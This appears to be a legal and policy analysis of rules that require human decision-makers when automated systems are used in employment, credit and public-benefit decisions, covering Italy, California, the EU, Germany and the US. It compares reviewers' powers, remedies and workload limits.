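A qualified reviewer may not receive the information she needs to check a decision. A loan officer who sees only a score from an agency such as SCHUFA cannot find a wrong entry in the data behind it, however well she understands lending. Colorado's use of the word "available" may leave a similar gap. If a vendor keeps the recordings of job interviews and passes on only the scores, an employer might argue that the recordings were not available to its reviewer.

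A quota on overrides can reduce an officer's authority even if her job description stays the same. Suppose a bank allows its officers to depart from the AI's recommendation in at most 5% of cases. An officer with 40 files a week can do so twice a week. If a third applicant also deserves a different answer, she cannot give it. Such a quota arguably fails California's test, because she can no longer change the decision based on her own analysis.

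A milder version lets officers agree with one click but requires a written justification and a manager's signature for every override. Asking for reasons can be justified, since an officer may override a sound score out of prejudice. But if only overrides need a reason, a tired officer with a long queue will find it easier to agree. A bank could ask for a short reason whether the officer agrees or disagrees.

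A reviewer's rank can also affect how free she is to override a tool. A junior member of the human resources department may have to check the output of a tool that her director chose and defended to the board. Each override suggests that the purchase was a mistake, and the director writes her appraisal. Under all four texts, the junior employee has authority if her employer has formally given it to her. Only the Platform Work Directive would forbid the director to punish her for overrides, and only if she oversaw decisions at a platform. Even then, she might struggle to show that her overrides led to a missed promotion.

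A person who meets every other condition can still lack the time to review each case properly. The hiring manager in the British regulator's case study only glanced at the candidates marked red. More training would probably not have helped her, because she needed fewer applications or more hours to review them.

### What overseers need from their tools and their jobs

Researchers who study the job of oversight have found needs that the statutes barely address. For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), Faas, Kerstan and colleagues ran workshops with four groups of three people from computer science and psychology. The participants had 20 minutes to check how an OpenAI model had marked 82 test answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. They had the students' answers, a sample solution and the marks on paper.

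Many graders tried to check everything, but found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about learning where the AI tended to award undeserved points and checking those places, or about focusing on borderline cases. Some preferred to check tests that were easy and enjoyable to grade, which doesn't help students whose answers are hard to mark.

This complicates a human-decision requirement because a decision-maker has to consider every case, which is the approach participants disliked. An overseer may instead sample cases and search for weak spots. The pace may explain some of the participants' frustration, and the workshops were not designed to measure whether one approach caught more errors than another.

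Participants said it would help to know exactly what their role was and how the AI reached its marks, to contribute something that mattered, and to talk to other overseers. Faas and colleagues link these wishes to a theory of work design in which good work is stimulating and tolerable, lets people master it and choose how to do it, and connects them with others.

They care about job satisfaction for a practical reason. They rely on an account by Sterz and colleagues, in which an effective overseer needs the power to intervene, enough knowledge, control over her own conduct (which she may lack if she is exhausted, for example) and the intention to do the job properly. The five conditions cover power and knowledge well, but they address exhaustion only through the condition on time, and they do not guarantee that she cares about doing the job properly. A statute cannot order her to care, but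 the way her employer designs the job can make it more or less likely that she will.

The study of the eight tutors tested how much help better software can be. Over three months, the tutors read anonymised conversations between the assistant and 159 students, and gave feedback on at least five conversations a week. They found the workload mostly tolerable and had a fair amount of freedom, but disliked the repetition and the lack of contact with students and one another. They also could not tell whether their feedback changed anything.

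The researchers made six changes to the interface. A filter that let tutors choose which conversations to concentrate on made the work more stimulating, and a feature for sharing examples with colleagues gave them a sense of community. The tutors still doubted whether their work mattered, with some justification, since the course staff used their feedback to update the assistant only once. Faas and colleagues conclude that an interface cannot make up for a missing link between overseers' actions and outcomes. The study followed eight people on one course who reviewed conversations that had already ended, so its findings apply less to people who decide cases themselves.

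A loan officer seldom learns whether her decisions were right, and the feedback she does get is one-sided. If she lends against the AI system's recommendation and the borrower defaults, the bank's records show her mistake. If she follows a recommendation to refuse someone who would have repaid, nobody finds out. Employers have the same problem with candidates they reject. Over time, decision-makers can come to fear only approving the wrong person, and follow the system whenever it recommends a refusal. A successful appeal is one of the few signs that a refusal was wrong, so organisations that want staff to learn from their decisions should tell them the results of appeals.

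## What do the rules require before someone is hired, disciplined or dismissed?

The strictest rule on employment decisions is Article 41 of Italy's Legislative Decree 179, which took effect on 23 October 2026. California has passed a weaker rule for discipline and dismissal that starts in July 2027, and the EU has one for people who find work through apps. All three give job applicants little protection.

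### Italy's Article 41

When an Italian employer uses AI, Article 41 requires the final decision to hire someone, change the terms of their job or end it to be made by a natural person with effective and autonomous power to decide. The rule also covers disciplinary sanctions and performance assessments, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Italy’s Legislative Decree No. 179 Addresses AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). An employer therefore cannot leave ratings to software and involve a manager only when dismissing the lowest-rated staff. This matters because a low rating often becomes the ground for a later dismissal.

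A manager who can only confirm what the system recommends lacks autonomous power. A National Law Review article advises employers to check that the decision-maker can assess the information behind the output, consider the individual's circumstances and depart from the recommendation. In Avvenire's *Intelligenza artificiale e obblighi aziendali* (2026), the lawyer Ettore Di Stefano warns that a human signature under the algorithm's decision will not be enough. This is lawyers' advice about a new law. The legal provision itself covers the decision-maker's power but does not specify what she must know.

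Under Article 41, the contract exception in Article 22 of the GDPR no longer applies to these decisions, and workers cannot waive the new rule by consenting.

The bigger change may be the remedy. Article 22 does not say what happens to a decision that breaches it, so a dismissed worker would usually complain to the data protection authority or sue for compensation. Under Article 41 the dismissal is void, meaning it has no legal effect, so she can argue that her job never ended.

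The same remedy works less well for other decisions. If software alone promotes someone, the promotion would seem to be void too, and she would lose it because of her employer's mistake. An unsuccessful applicant would gain little if a court declared her rejection void, because that would not give her a contract.

Most applicants cannot use Article 41. Under the decree, searching for and selecting candidates does not count as a final decision to hire, even when it shuts someone out of the later stages. An employer with 1,000 applicants could therefore let software reject 900 of them without breaching the article. Legislators added this exclusion while parliament was examining the draft. Dagnino objects that a rejection affects a candidate just as much at the first stage as at the last. He also asks where the last stage begins, and whether software could reduce the candidates to two and leave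 a manager to choose between them on the AI's recommendation.

Article 22 still applies to the 900 rejections despite the exclusion, so the automated screening is lawful only if the employer can rely on one of the article's exceptions. Dagnino notes that European data protection authorities had already accepted in their 2018 guidelines that the exceptions might cover recruitment. The decree leaves applicants in Italy in roughly the same legal position as before.

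The wording added for recruitment may also weaken the rule for existing staff. The decree uses two Italian phrases, *decisione definitiva* and *decisione finale*, which both translate as "final decision". Dagnino fears that employers will interpret the second more narrowly to escape the rule, since the text now applies that phrase to decisions about employees as well. For example, an employer might argue that an automatic suspension during an inquiry is not yet a *decisione finale* and does not require a human. The article is only six weeks old, so courts have had little chance to rule on this.

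### California's SB 947

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, known as the "No Robo Bosses Act", on 30 September 2026. From 1 July 2027, it applies to discipline and termination decisions by both public and private employers. The bill defines an automated decision system as a process derived from AI, statistics or data analytics that issues a score, classification or recommendation to assist or replace human judgement (CalMatters, *SB 947*, 2026). Lawyers writing in the National Law Review think this could include productivity scores, attendance analytics and customer ratings.

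The law first forbids an employer to rely solely on such a system when it disciplines or dismisses someone.

The second step applies if the employer "primarily relies" on the system's output. The employer must then direct a human to corroborate the decision, which means finding support for it. That person may use the data that went into the output "or other relevant corroborating or supporting information", such as personnel files, the employee's work, managers' evaluations or interviews with witnesses.

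If the employer cannot corroborate the output, or the person checking it concludes that it is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use the output for the decision. The employer may still dismiss the employee on other grounds. For example, if a productivity score proves wrong but a supervisor saw the employee stealing, the employer can dismiss him for the theft.

If the employer bases its decision on the output, it must tell the employee in writing that it relied primarily on the system and that a human corroborated the result.

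The law requires a person to corroborate the AI's output, but it does not require her to make the final decision, know the job or understand the system. If she finds the output misleading, the employer cannot use it, but she has no power to block the dismissal itself.

The reviewer's task also encourages her to agree with the decision, because someone told to corroborate it will naturally look for evidence in its favour. The statute describes every source it lists as "corroborating or supporting information". An earlier version would have required a human reviewer to conduct "an independent investigation" and compile the supporting information, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. The final text requires no investigation and lets her use the data the system has already processed.

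An employer can avoid the second step if it did not primarily rely on the system, but the statute does not define that phrase. A manager who read a productivity score and a supervisor's report before dismissing someone could say that the report mattered more, and nobody could directly check whether that was true.

SB 947 deals with this partly by shifting the burden of proof. Once someone shows that the employer used a system to make the decision, the employer must prove either that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules on human checking and notice. The clause is inconsistently drafted, because it shifts the burden for a "disciplinary or deactivation decision" without mentioning termination, but then includes termination in what the employer must prove. "Deactivation", the closing of a worker's account on an app, seems to be left over from an earlier version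 that covered such closures. The lawyers in the National Law Review read the clause as covering dismissals, which makes more sense of the law as a whole, but an employer could argue otherwise.

The state's Labor Commissioner may investigate violations, issue citations and sue. While a case is pending, the commissioner can order temporary relief to preserve the status quo, which might keep an employee in her job. Public prosecutors can also sue. The civil penalty is $500 per violation, a small sum for a large company unless it has broken the law many times. A court may also award punitive damages and legal fees.

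Earlier versions of the bill let workers sue for damages and required the commissioner to enforce the law. Legislators removed that right to sue and made enforcement optional for the commissioner. Employees may still try to sue under the Private Attorneys General Act, a California statute that lets workers enforce the labour code on behalf of themselves and their colleagues.

SB 947 does not make any dismissal void. A union can waive the law's protection, but only explicitly, and only if the collective agreement sets wages and working conditions and protects employees from algorithmic management. The statute does not give individual employees this option. It also exempts some systems that employers need to comply with federal rules or contracts on aircraft development and defence.

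### Why the governor vetoed SB 7

SB 947 is a narrower version of SB 7, which Newsom vetoed on 13 October 2025. Like SB 947, SB 7 would have stopped employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss people. But it would also have required written notice to employees and job applicants about the use of AI in employment decisions generally. According to Ballard Spahr's *California Governor Vetoes Employment Automated Decision Systems Bill*, it would have given both employees and contractors access to the data used.

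Newsom agreed that unregulated systems could harm workers. In his veto message, quoted by the National Law Review, he criticized the bill's "overly broad restrictions" and "unfocused notification requirements on any business using even the most innocuous tools". He also said the bill failed to deal directly with misuse. According to the law firm Fisher Phillips, another reason for the veto was that SB 7 overlapped with the new privacy regulations on automated decisions. The legislature did not override the veto.

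SB 947 kept the ban on sole reliance, so the governor seems to have objected mostly to SB 7's notices and breadth. Under the new law, an employer must give notice only after it has relied primarily on a system to discipline or dismiss someone. An employer that gives this notice need not give a substantially similar one under most other state laws, although the privacy regulations still apply. These changes also removed the protection SB 7 had offered applicants and contractors.

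### An employee on protected leave

Suppose a warehouse worker takes 15 days of legally protected leave over two months to care for her sick father. Her employer's attendance system reads her timecards but not her leave records, which the personnel department keeps separately. The system flags her as chronically absent and recommends dismissal. Another article in the National Law Review uses a similar case to explain SB 947.

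In California, the employer could not legally dismiss her on the flag alone. If the flag is the main reason, the employer must have someone corroborate the decision. Anyone who opens her personnel file will find the leave and should conclude that the flag is misleading. The employer cannot then use the flag to discipline or dismiss her.

The better reading of SB 947 is that comparing the flag only with the timecards is not enough. The two would match, because she really was absent for 15 days, and the employer could say that it had corroborated the decision with the data behind the output, as the statute allows. But the law requires a human to corroborate the decision, and the timecards show only that she was away, not that her absence justified dismissing her. SB 947 also forbids employers to use a system to violate other employment laws, so she could complain on that ground if the dismissal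 broke the rules on leave.

In Italy, the result depends more on who decided. If a manager signs a dismissal letter that the system drafted and never looks into the absences, she has not exercised autonomous power and the dismissal is void. If she has the authority to refuse and spends half an hour on the timecards, but dismisses the worker without thinking to ask about leave, the decision is bad but arguably her own. Article 41 might then give the worker only an explanation, and the worker would have to challenge the dismissal under the ordinary law on leave and unfair dismissal.

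To be safe under both laws, an employer would need a manager who is free to reject the recommendation and who also opens the leave file, although neither law clearly requires both.

The remedies differ more than the duties do. If a dismissal is void, an Italian employer may have to take the worker back, whereas a California employer that skipped the check might pay $500, unless the commissioner or a court orders more.

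The Italian rule might not apply to a simple attendance system. Dagnino ties the ban to certain high-risk AI systems, including tools for monitoring workers' behaviour, while Greenberg Traurig describes it as covering AI systems generally. Either way, the tool must be AI, and the EU's definition requires an AI system to infer how to produce its output. Software that counts absences and flags everyone with more than ten may not meet that definition. The worker could still rely on Article 22 of the GDPR, which covers automated processing of any kind. California's definition includes data analytics but excludes calculators and databases, so lawyers could also dispute whether it covers an absence counter.

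### Couriers, drivers and others who work through apps

Neither law would help a self-employed courier, because Article 41 binds employers, not businesses that engage contractors, and SB 947 protects only employees. The EU's Platform Work Directive covers everyone who performs platform work, whatever their employment status. Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) notes that this includes cleaners, carers and translators as well as couriers and drivers.

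Under Article 10(5) of the directive (EUR-Lex), any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's contract or account "shall be taken by a human being". The same applies to any other decision that does the worker equivalent harm. The provision has no exception for consent, contractual necessity or platforms with millions of workers.

In the European Commission's example of a tutoring platform, software suspends teachers with low ratings and later closes their accounts. Article 10(5) would require a person to make both decisions. The software could still calculate the rating and recommend a suspension, but the account would have to stay open until someone had decided.

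The directive is less clear about what the human must do. It sets no standard of competence for that person and does not say how carefully they must review a decision, so a platform might try to comply by giving one employee a list of 500 accounts and a button to approve the decisions.

Other provisions make that riskier. The platform must give written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect, and a worker who asks for a review must receive a substantiated reply within two weeks. If the decision infringed her rights, the platform must correct it within two weeks of making it, or pay compensation if correction is impossible. The deadline for correction can therefore pass before the worker gets a reply. A courier who asks for a review ten days after losing her account might not get a reply until day 24, ten days after that deadline. Breaches can lead to fines up to the GDPR's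 higher ceiling of €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater.

These rules depend on national governments, because a directive generally binds private companies only once a member state writes it into national law. Only four of the 27 member states met the deadline of 2 December 2026, Stawiska reported the next day in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* (2026). 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026) names them as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia. Human Rights Watch had counted three in late November, before Lithuania joined them, and found that eight states, including Germany, had not published a draft.

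About ten of the other member states had finished consultations or published plans, according to 444, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia already met parts of the directive. But if an algorithm closes a Berlin courier's account today, she cannot yet rely on Article 10(5) against the platform. She can still rely on Article 22 of the GDPR, subject to its exceptions, and on any protection existing German law gives her.

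The European Commission can take governments that are late in implementing a directive to the Court of Justice, which fined Germany €34 million in 2025 for implementing a whistle-blower directive late. Human Rights Watch suspects that some governments are waiting because they hope the EU will weaken the rules, since employers' groups have asked the Commission to rewrite parts of them.

### Job applicants have the least protection

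None of these laws requires a person to consider an application before software rejects it. Italy's decree excludes screening, and SB 947 does not cover hiring. The Platform Work Directive limits the data that platforms may process about applicants and gives applicants a right to information about the systems used in recruitment. Its article on data expressly applies from the start of recruitment, but Article 10 has no such wording and refers to people who already perform platform work.

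The National Law Review's article on SB 947 lists Colorado, Connecticut, Illinois, New York City and Texas as places that restrict automated tools in decisions such as hiring, promotion and dismissal. Such restrictions do not necessarily require a person to make the final decision. Colorado's law, for instance, offers applicants at most a human review after software has rejected them. Other laws require employers to audit their tools for bias or to tell applicants about them.

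An applicant who thinks software rejected her unfairly may therefore have to rely on discrimination law. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that screened applicants with software from Workday, an American supplier of personnel systems, and all of them rejected him. He filed a class action against Workday itself. *Assigning Responsibility When AI Discriminates Against Job Applicants* (Montgomery, 2026) reports that a federal judge in San Francisco allowed the case to proceed on 22 June 2026. Workday must answer claims that its tools broke California's civil rights law and the Americans with Disabilities Act, partly by using signs of disability such as gaps in a person's work history. The judge has not found that the tools discriminated.

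Workday replies that its software evaluates applicants' qualifications, but the employer decides whom to hire. The same judge had earlier allowed a claim that a supplier can share liability when an employer hands part of its hiring to the supplier's tools.

SCHUFA made much the same argument about its credit scores, and lost because banks refused nearly everyone with a poor score. The American case is about a different legal question, but evidence of how often employers interviewed people whom the software had marked down would help to test Workday's argument. Employers who often did so were choosing for themselves, but if they almost never did, the software had settled most of those applications before a recruiter saw them.

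Montgomery thinks a recruiter's presence should carry little weight. She argues that recruiters see a recommendation but not the reasoning behind it, and work with systems designed to process applications quickly. Their approval is then recorded as a human decision, even if they had no practical alternative. Her argument is plausible and matches what the British regulator found when it studied recruitment, but her article offers no evidence about how Workday's customers used its scores.

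Her argument does point to a risk in weak requirements for a human decision. A supplier can say that the employer decided, and the employer can say that it followed a tested and neutral tool. If a recruiter's click satisfies the law, both have a better excuse than if the software had openly made the decision.

Even a complete victory for Mobley would not require employers to have a human make the final decision. It could make suppliers liable for tools that discriminate, which would give them a reason to test those tools more carefully. But an employer could still let software reject 900 people without anyone reading their applications, as long as it did not discriminate unlawfully. An applicant rejected because the software misread the dates on her CV would have no claim under discrimination law unless the error was connected to a protected characteristic.

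## What do the rules require before credit is refused?

Loan applicants have little more right than job applicants to a human decision before they are refused. Lenders make a great many credit decisions and have long automated them. In its annual report, *Tätigkeitsbericht Datenschutz 2025*, Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI) describes decisions by algorithm, with no human involved, as everyday practice in the credit industry.

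Many credit decisions also concern small sums. Since 20 November 2026, German law has treated many "buy now, pay later" offers as credit, so someone who wants to pay for €60 shoes in instalments must first pass a creditworthiness check. Few lenders would pay an officer to review that application. Most legislators have therefore given applicants a right to human review after a refusal, but have not required it beforehand.

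### The EU's Consumer Credit Directive

The main European rule is Article 18(8) of *Directive (EU) 2023/2225 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), which has applied since 20 November 2026. If a lender's assessment of creditworthiness "involves the use of automated processing of personal data", the consumer can demand human intervention. The text, as reproduced by LawPlayer, defines this as the right to get a clear explanation of the assessment (including the logic and risks of the automated processing), to give her own view, and to ask the lender to review the assessment and its decision.

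Article 18(8) covers far more decisions than Article 22 of the GDPR because it applies whenever an assessment "involves" automated processing, rather than only when a decision is based "solely" on it. Unlike Article 22, it protects an applicant whose loan officer read her file but gave the most weight to the score.

The Directive does not require a person to take part before credit is refused, and Article 18(8) sets no standard of competence for whoever reviews the decision. Guillem Izquierdo, in *Los derechos del consumidor*, doubts that these safeguards will help consumers much, partly because the lender reviews its own assessment and may refuse again.

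National legislators have little room to go further than the Directive. According to the Austrian Parliament's papers on its implementing bill, the Directive fully harmonises the law in the areas it covers, so a country may not depart from it there, even to protect consumers better. Italy could require a human to make the final decision on a dismissal, but a country that wanted the same rule for consumer loans would probably have to show that the rule falls outside the Directive's scope.

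Member states had until 20 November 2025 to write the Directive into national law. Germany missed that date by almost six months, but its act still took effect when the new rules began to apply. The *Gesetz zur Umsetzung der Richtlinie (EU) 2023/2225 über Verbraucherkreditverträge* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026) requires a lender to tell an applicant about a refusal without delay and, where appropriate, refer her to debt advice. The lender may lend only if she is likely to repay, so a reviewer needs evidence that she can afford the loan before reversing a refusal.

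### How Germany responded to *SCHUFA*

After *SCHUFA*, many credit scores needed an exception to Article 22. German legislators created a new one in section 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act, when they could instead have required lenders to rely less on scores. Section 37a also took effect on 20 November 2026.

*Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz* (2026), a report by the Deutscher Bundestag's legal affairs committee, explains that the section allows businesses to make solely automated decisions when they produce or use a score to decide on a contract with someone. A German bank can therefore let software refuse the €8,000 loan without arguing that automation is "necessary" for the contract.

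Under the section, a score may not use sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin, or the person's age, sex, name, address, social media data or bank account payments. An agency may count an unpaid debt only in certain cases, for example if a court has confirmed it or the debtor has expressly acknowledged it. It may also count a debt that the debtor has not disputed, if the creditor sent at least two written reminders and warned that it might report the debt.

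If an applicant asks, whoever produces the score must tell her which data and criteria it used, how it weighted the most influential ones, how much the score reveals and who received it. She can also contest a decision based on the score, give her view and obtain "a decision by a natural person". That wording is stronger than the GDPR's "human intervention", which a lender might claim to provide by having an employee explain the result. But the committee says it only meant to adopt the GDPR's minimum standard, so courts might not interpret the wording as requiring more.

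The committee expects about 20,000 such challenges a year, based on a very rough assumption that 5% of people with a less than positive result would contest it. If so, no person would reconsider the cases of the other 95%. The committee allows 15 minutes for each challenge, including time to gather the data and write a reply. That may be enough to correct a wrong entry, but it is short for a fresh look at someone's finances.

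The AfD, an opposition party, argued in committee that applicants would consent to the use of the excluded data to get better terms. The section leaves the GDPR's consent exception in place, so this is a real risk, especially for people who badly need a loan.

While parliament worked on the new law, German courts disagreed about how someone can prove that a score determined a lender's decision. PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions* describes a March 2025 ruling in which the Bamberg Regional Court inferred the score's role from its commercial use and from letters from banks. The court barred SCHUFA from producing the claimant's score by purely automated means.

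Munich's higher regional court (OLG München) took a stricter view that September in *Keine Unterlassungs- und Schadensersatzansprüche wegen automatisierter Bonitätsscoreermittlung durch Wirtschaftsauskunftei* (2025). It held that a claimant can stop automated scoring under Article 22 only if she proves the necessary facts in her own case. This is hard because the applicant usually doesn't know how the bank used the score.

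The same disagreement affects the right to an explanation. When *SCHUFA* returned to the Wiesbaden court that had referred it, the court held that the company's standard descriptions of its scoring were not enough, as PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers* reports. It relied partly on a later EU judgment, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. But a Bavarian court, in a ruling published by Gesetze Bayern (2025), held that an agency need not reveal its scoring logic if nobody has shown that the score was an Article 22 decision.

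Germany's Federal Court of Justice heard a case on this question on 18 June 2026. According to ad-hoc news (2026), the judges leaned towards the narrower view and set 21 October for their ruling. Section 37a should make the dispute less important for new scores, because it requires anyone who produces a covered score to explain it on request. On that wording, the applicant does not have to prove that the score determined a bank's decision.

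### The Hamburg fine

An applicant can hardly contest a refusal without knowing the reason. In September 2025, Hamburg's data protection authority announced a €492,000 fine against a financial company for failing to explain automated refusals, according to HmbBfDI's *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025). The company's software had refused credit cards to several people with good credit records, with no human involved in the decisions.

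When the applicants asked why the company had refused them, its answers were too general for them to understand the reasons. datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe* describes the replies as boilerplate.

According to the authority's annual report, the company should have told applicants in plain terms, when it collected their data, which criteria its system used. Once they asked, it should have told each of them which factors had decided their case. An applicant with a good credit record might have been refused because of a mistyped income or a rule unrelated to her finances. Without knowing the reason, she could not tell a reviewer what to check.

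The authority fined the company for failing to explain its refusals, not for lacking a human decision-maker. The company worked with the authority on wording that would explain refusals without revealing trade secrets. The authority reduced the fine considerably for this cooperation, and the company accepted it. Berlin's authority had fined a bank €300,000 in a similar case, according to BlnBDI's *Computer sagt Nein* (2023).

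### American law requires reasons but no person

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, generally give a lender 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. If the lender refuses her, it must state its main reasons specifically or tell her that she can ask for them. It may not say only that her score was too low. Neither the act nor the regulation requires a person to make or reconsider the decision.

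If the lender relied on a credit report to refuse credit, the Fair Credit Reporting Act lets the applicant get a free copy and dispute mistakes in it. The credit agency must then investigate, but the lender does not have to reopen the application.

Complex models make it harder to give specific reasons for refusing credit. In 2022, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator for consumer lending, said in Circular 2022-03 that lenders may not use a complex algorithm if it prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons.

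The bureau withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025 (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). NCLC (2025), a publisher of legal guides for consumer lawyers, counts 67 documents withdrawn that day. Several covered refusals by AI or complex credit models (WBK, *Federal Regulatory Developments*). The bureau's reasons included a plan to cut back enforcement that overlaps with other regulators' work, according to the law firm Krieg DeVault. The bureau also argued that guidance is not binding and gives nobody any rights.

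The withdrawal did not change the duty to give specific reasons, which comes from the act and the regulation. Neither contains an exception for complicated models, so a lender that cannot say why its model refused someone still breaks the law. NCLC adds that lawyers can still use the withdrawn interpretations in court. But with less enforcement by the bureau, applicants are more likely to have to bring cases themselves.

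### One refusal under four sets of rules

If a model rejected the woman's application for €8,000 and nobody opened her file, her rights would differ from place to place. None of the four sets of rules in the table would have required a person to decide first, provided the German score meets the conditions of section 37a. The table assumes Colorado's law is already in force and covers her lender.

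| Where she applies | What she can find out | Whether a person must reconsider |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | The data and main criteria behind the score, and their weight | Yes, if she contests the refusal |
| United Kingdom | Information about the automated decision | Yes, if she asks |
| Colorado | The system's role in the refusal, plus the reasons federal law requires | Only to the extent commercially reasonable |
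| US federal law alone | The main reasons, and the contents of any credit report used | No |

If the model refused her because the credit agency had recorded a stranger's debt under her name, she has a remedy in all four places. Under US federal law, she would learn that an unpaid debt counted against her, and could then get her report, dispute the entry and apply again. This takes longer than a review by the lender, but it deals with the mistake.

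A refusal is harder for the applicant to challenge if the data are correct but leave something out. Perhaps she started a permanent job three weeks ago, after years of temporary work, and the model treats a short time in a job as a risk. An American lender could give "length of employment" as its reason, and she would have nothing to dispute because the reason would be true. In Germany or the United Kingdom, she could send in her new contract and have a person consider it.

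An applicant in Germany has a firmer right to a reviewer than one in Colorado, who might not get a review at all. But Germany's section 37a requires only that the reviewer be a "natural person", while a reviewer in Colorado would need training and enough information to understand the model's limits.

### Can overrides bring discrimination back?

Cost aside, lenders object to human involvement because a model applies the same criteria to everyone, whereas officers who are allowed to override it can treat similar applicants differently.

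Suppose a bank's model refuses 1,000 people who score just below its cut-off. Half are from an ethnic minority, and the files in both halves are equally good. Officers then review the refusals and approve 50 of the 500 majority applicants but only 25 of the 500 minority applicants. Each approval may look like reasonable leniency, but together they favour the majority two to one. Review on request can add to the problem, because people who know their rights and write a good letter are more likely to get a second chance.

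Section 37a keeps names, ages, sexes and addresses out of the score because they could lead to discrimination. But the person who decides after a challenge may see all of them on the application form. General discrimination law still applies to that person, but finding out what influenced her is harder than checking which data went into a score.

A consistent model can still make the same mistake about everyone in a similar position. In a German study, the institut für finanzdienstleistungen's *Zu viel Standardisierung führt zu ungerechtfertigter Verweigerung von Krediten* (2024), banks and online retailers estimated that about 6% of credit refusals were unjustified. The institute blames too much standardisation, which a person looking at the individual case could in principle correct. But the figure is the industry's own estimate, and it does not show that officers would find the wrongly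 refused applicants without making new mistakes about others.

The objection is strongest against officers who may override a score for any reason. It is much weaker against a reviewer who removes another person's debt from an applicant's file or considers a new employment contract, because she acts on evidence that the model lacked or got wrong. A bank could limit overrides to such evidence and hide names and addresses from reviewers where possible.

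The bank should also compare how often its officers override refusals for different groups, since no single file would reveal the pattern in the example. A bank may be unable to make this comparison directly for ethnic groups, because the GDPR restricts the use of data on ethnicity and Regulation B generally forbids American lenders to ask about race when someone applies for an ordinary consumer loan.

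## What do the rules require for public benefits, health cover and other essential services?

Since 1939, American law has allowed only particular people to make certain decisions about public benefits. Newer rules on health insurance mostly require a doctor to decide before an insurer refuses care. If a landlord or an electricity company turns someone away, that person usually has to rely on the general rules described earlier, such as Article 22 of the GDPR.

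### Civil servants appointed on merit

When Congress created unemployment insurance in 1935, it left hiring to the states. Payments soon ran weeks late, and President Roosevelt complained that incompetent, politically chosen staff were doing harm (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluation as Due Process*). In 1939 Congress told the states to hire on merit, which now means choosing and promoting staff for their ability and protecting them from party pressure.

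Congress was trying to keep out political appointees, but a rule that only civil servants appointed on merit may decide claims also bars computers from deciding them. The rule therefore became a requirement for human decisions almost by accident. How strict it is depends on the programme.

The rule is clearest for unemployment insurance. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Program Letter No. 12-01, Change 2* (2021) reserves four tasks for merit staff: advising a claimant about her case, analysing the facts to reach a determination, making the determination, and directly supervising the people who do this work. A contractor may write down a claimant's answers but must refer any question about whether she qualifies to merit staff. The letter also forbids states to use automated systems to determine that someone was overpaid or committed fraud.

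Federal regulations let only merit staff interview applicants for food assistance (SNAP) or certify that they qualify. A study for the federal agency in charge took this to mean that a worker must "make the final decision on every case". Ho and colleagues point out that the regulation doesn't use the words "final decision".

The rule for Medicaid, the public health cover for people on low incomes, is looser. Under the federal regulation in eCFR's *Single State agency*, a state's Medicaid agency may delegate eligibility decisions only to a government agency that hires on merit, but the regulation does not require a person there to make the decision. States can renew someone's cover using data they already hold, without contacting them, according to HFMA, an association of healthcare finance managers. Before ending cover, states must give the person ten days' notice and the right to a hearing.

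### Deadlines that the staff cannot meet

Federal rules also limit how long states can take. SNAP applicants should receive their benefits within 30 days, but in 2023 twenty states met that deadline less than 80% of the time. Alaska, which met it 39% of the time, had 142 caseworkers and said it needed nearly 200. During the pandemic, some states received up to 33 times their usual number of unemployment claims. One of them estimated that it needed at least three times as many staff, but it increased its staff by 42%.

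A state in that position can miss the deadline or let software do work that may belong to merit staff. Many states chose the software, according to Ho and colleagues, who blame contradictory federal guidance and the shortage of staff. The Labor Department's 2021 letter reserves every eligibility determination for merit staff. In its 2012 handbook, the department acknowledges that some states let software decide certain questions, such as whether a claimant was available for work, and accepts this as long as the facts "lead to only one conclusion". That condition is hard to apply because the same answer on a form can cover different circumstances. For example, a claimant who ticks a box to say that she was unavailable on Tuesday may have been abroad or at the dentist.

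Under a compromise in SNAP, a bot prepares the case and a person approves it. The USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Use of Advanced Automation in SNAP* (2025) lists what states have done. In Georgia, a bot fills in the details of some renewal applications and flags mismatches, and a merit worker reviews the case and renews the benefit. In Illinois, Kentucky and New Mexico, software processes a household's periodic report by itself if nothing has changed, and sends every other report to a merit worker.

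Most of these bots can only leave a benefit unchanged or hand the case to a person. In Texas, however, a bot compares SNAP records with death records and, if it finds a perfect match for someone who lives alone, sends a notice that the benefit will stop. This is sensible if the person has died, but if the death record is wrong, the recipient has to open the letter and object.

These bots follow fixed rules. A state that wants to use AI must first get the agency's approval. It must also explain how the system would affect merit staff's duties and how the state would audit individual actions if someone appealed.

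Merit staffing has not made SNAP decisions reliable. Ho and colleagues report that in 2023 nearly half of all SNAP denials were either improper or came without adequate notice. Because the figure combines wrong decisions with inadequate notices, it doesn't show that half of those people were eligible for food assistance. But trained civil servants are supposed to certify every SNAP applicant, so the figure makes it harder to argue against automation on accuracy alone.

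### Looser rules on who the human is

The federal government has relaxed the merit rule. In *Certifying the Use of a Merit Personnel System* (2025), the Office of Personnel Management, which sets the standards, withdrew its 2024 position that states must use their own employees. States may now choose how to staff a programme unless another law or regulation prevents it.

SNAP has such a law. In May 2026 the USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP): Merit Personnel and Waivers* (2026) said the agency was still working out how the two fit together. In the meantime, the agency invited states to apply for trials in which people outside the merit system certify applicants. The agency's earlier guidance says that without such a trial, those people may answer questions and help with forms, but may not enter data that could affect a household's eligibility.

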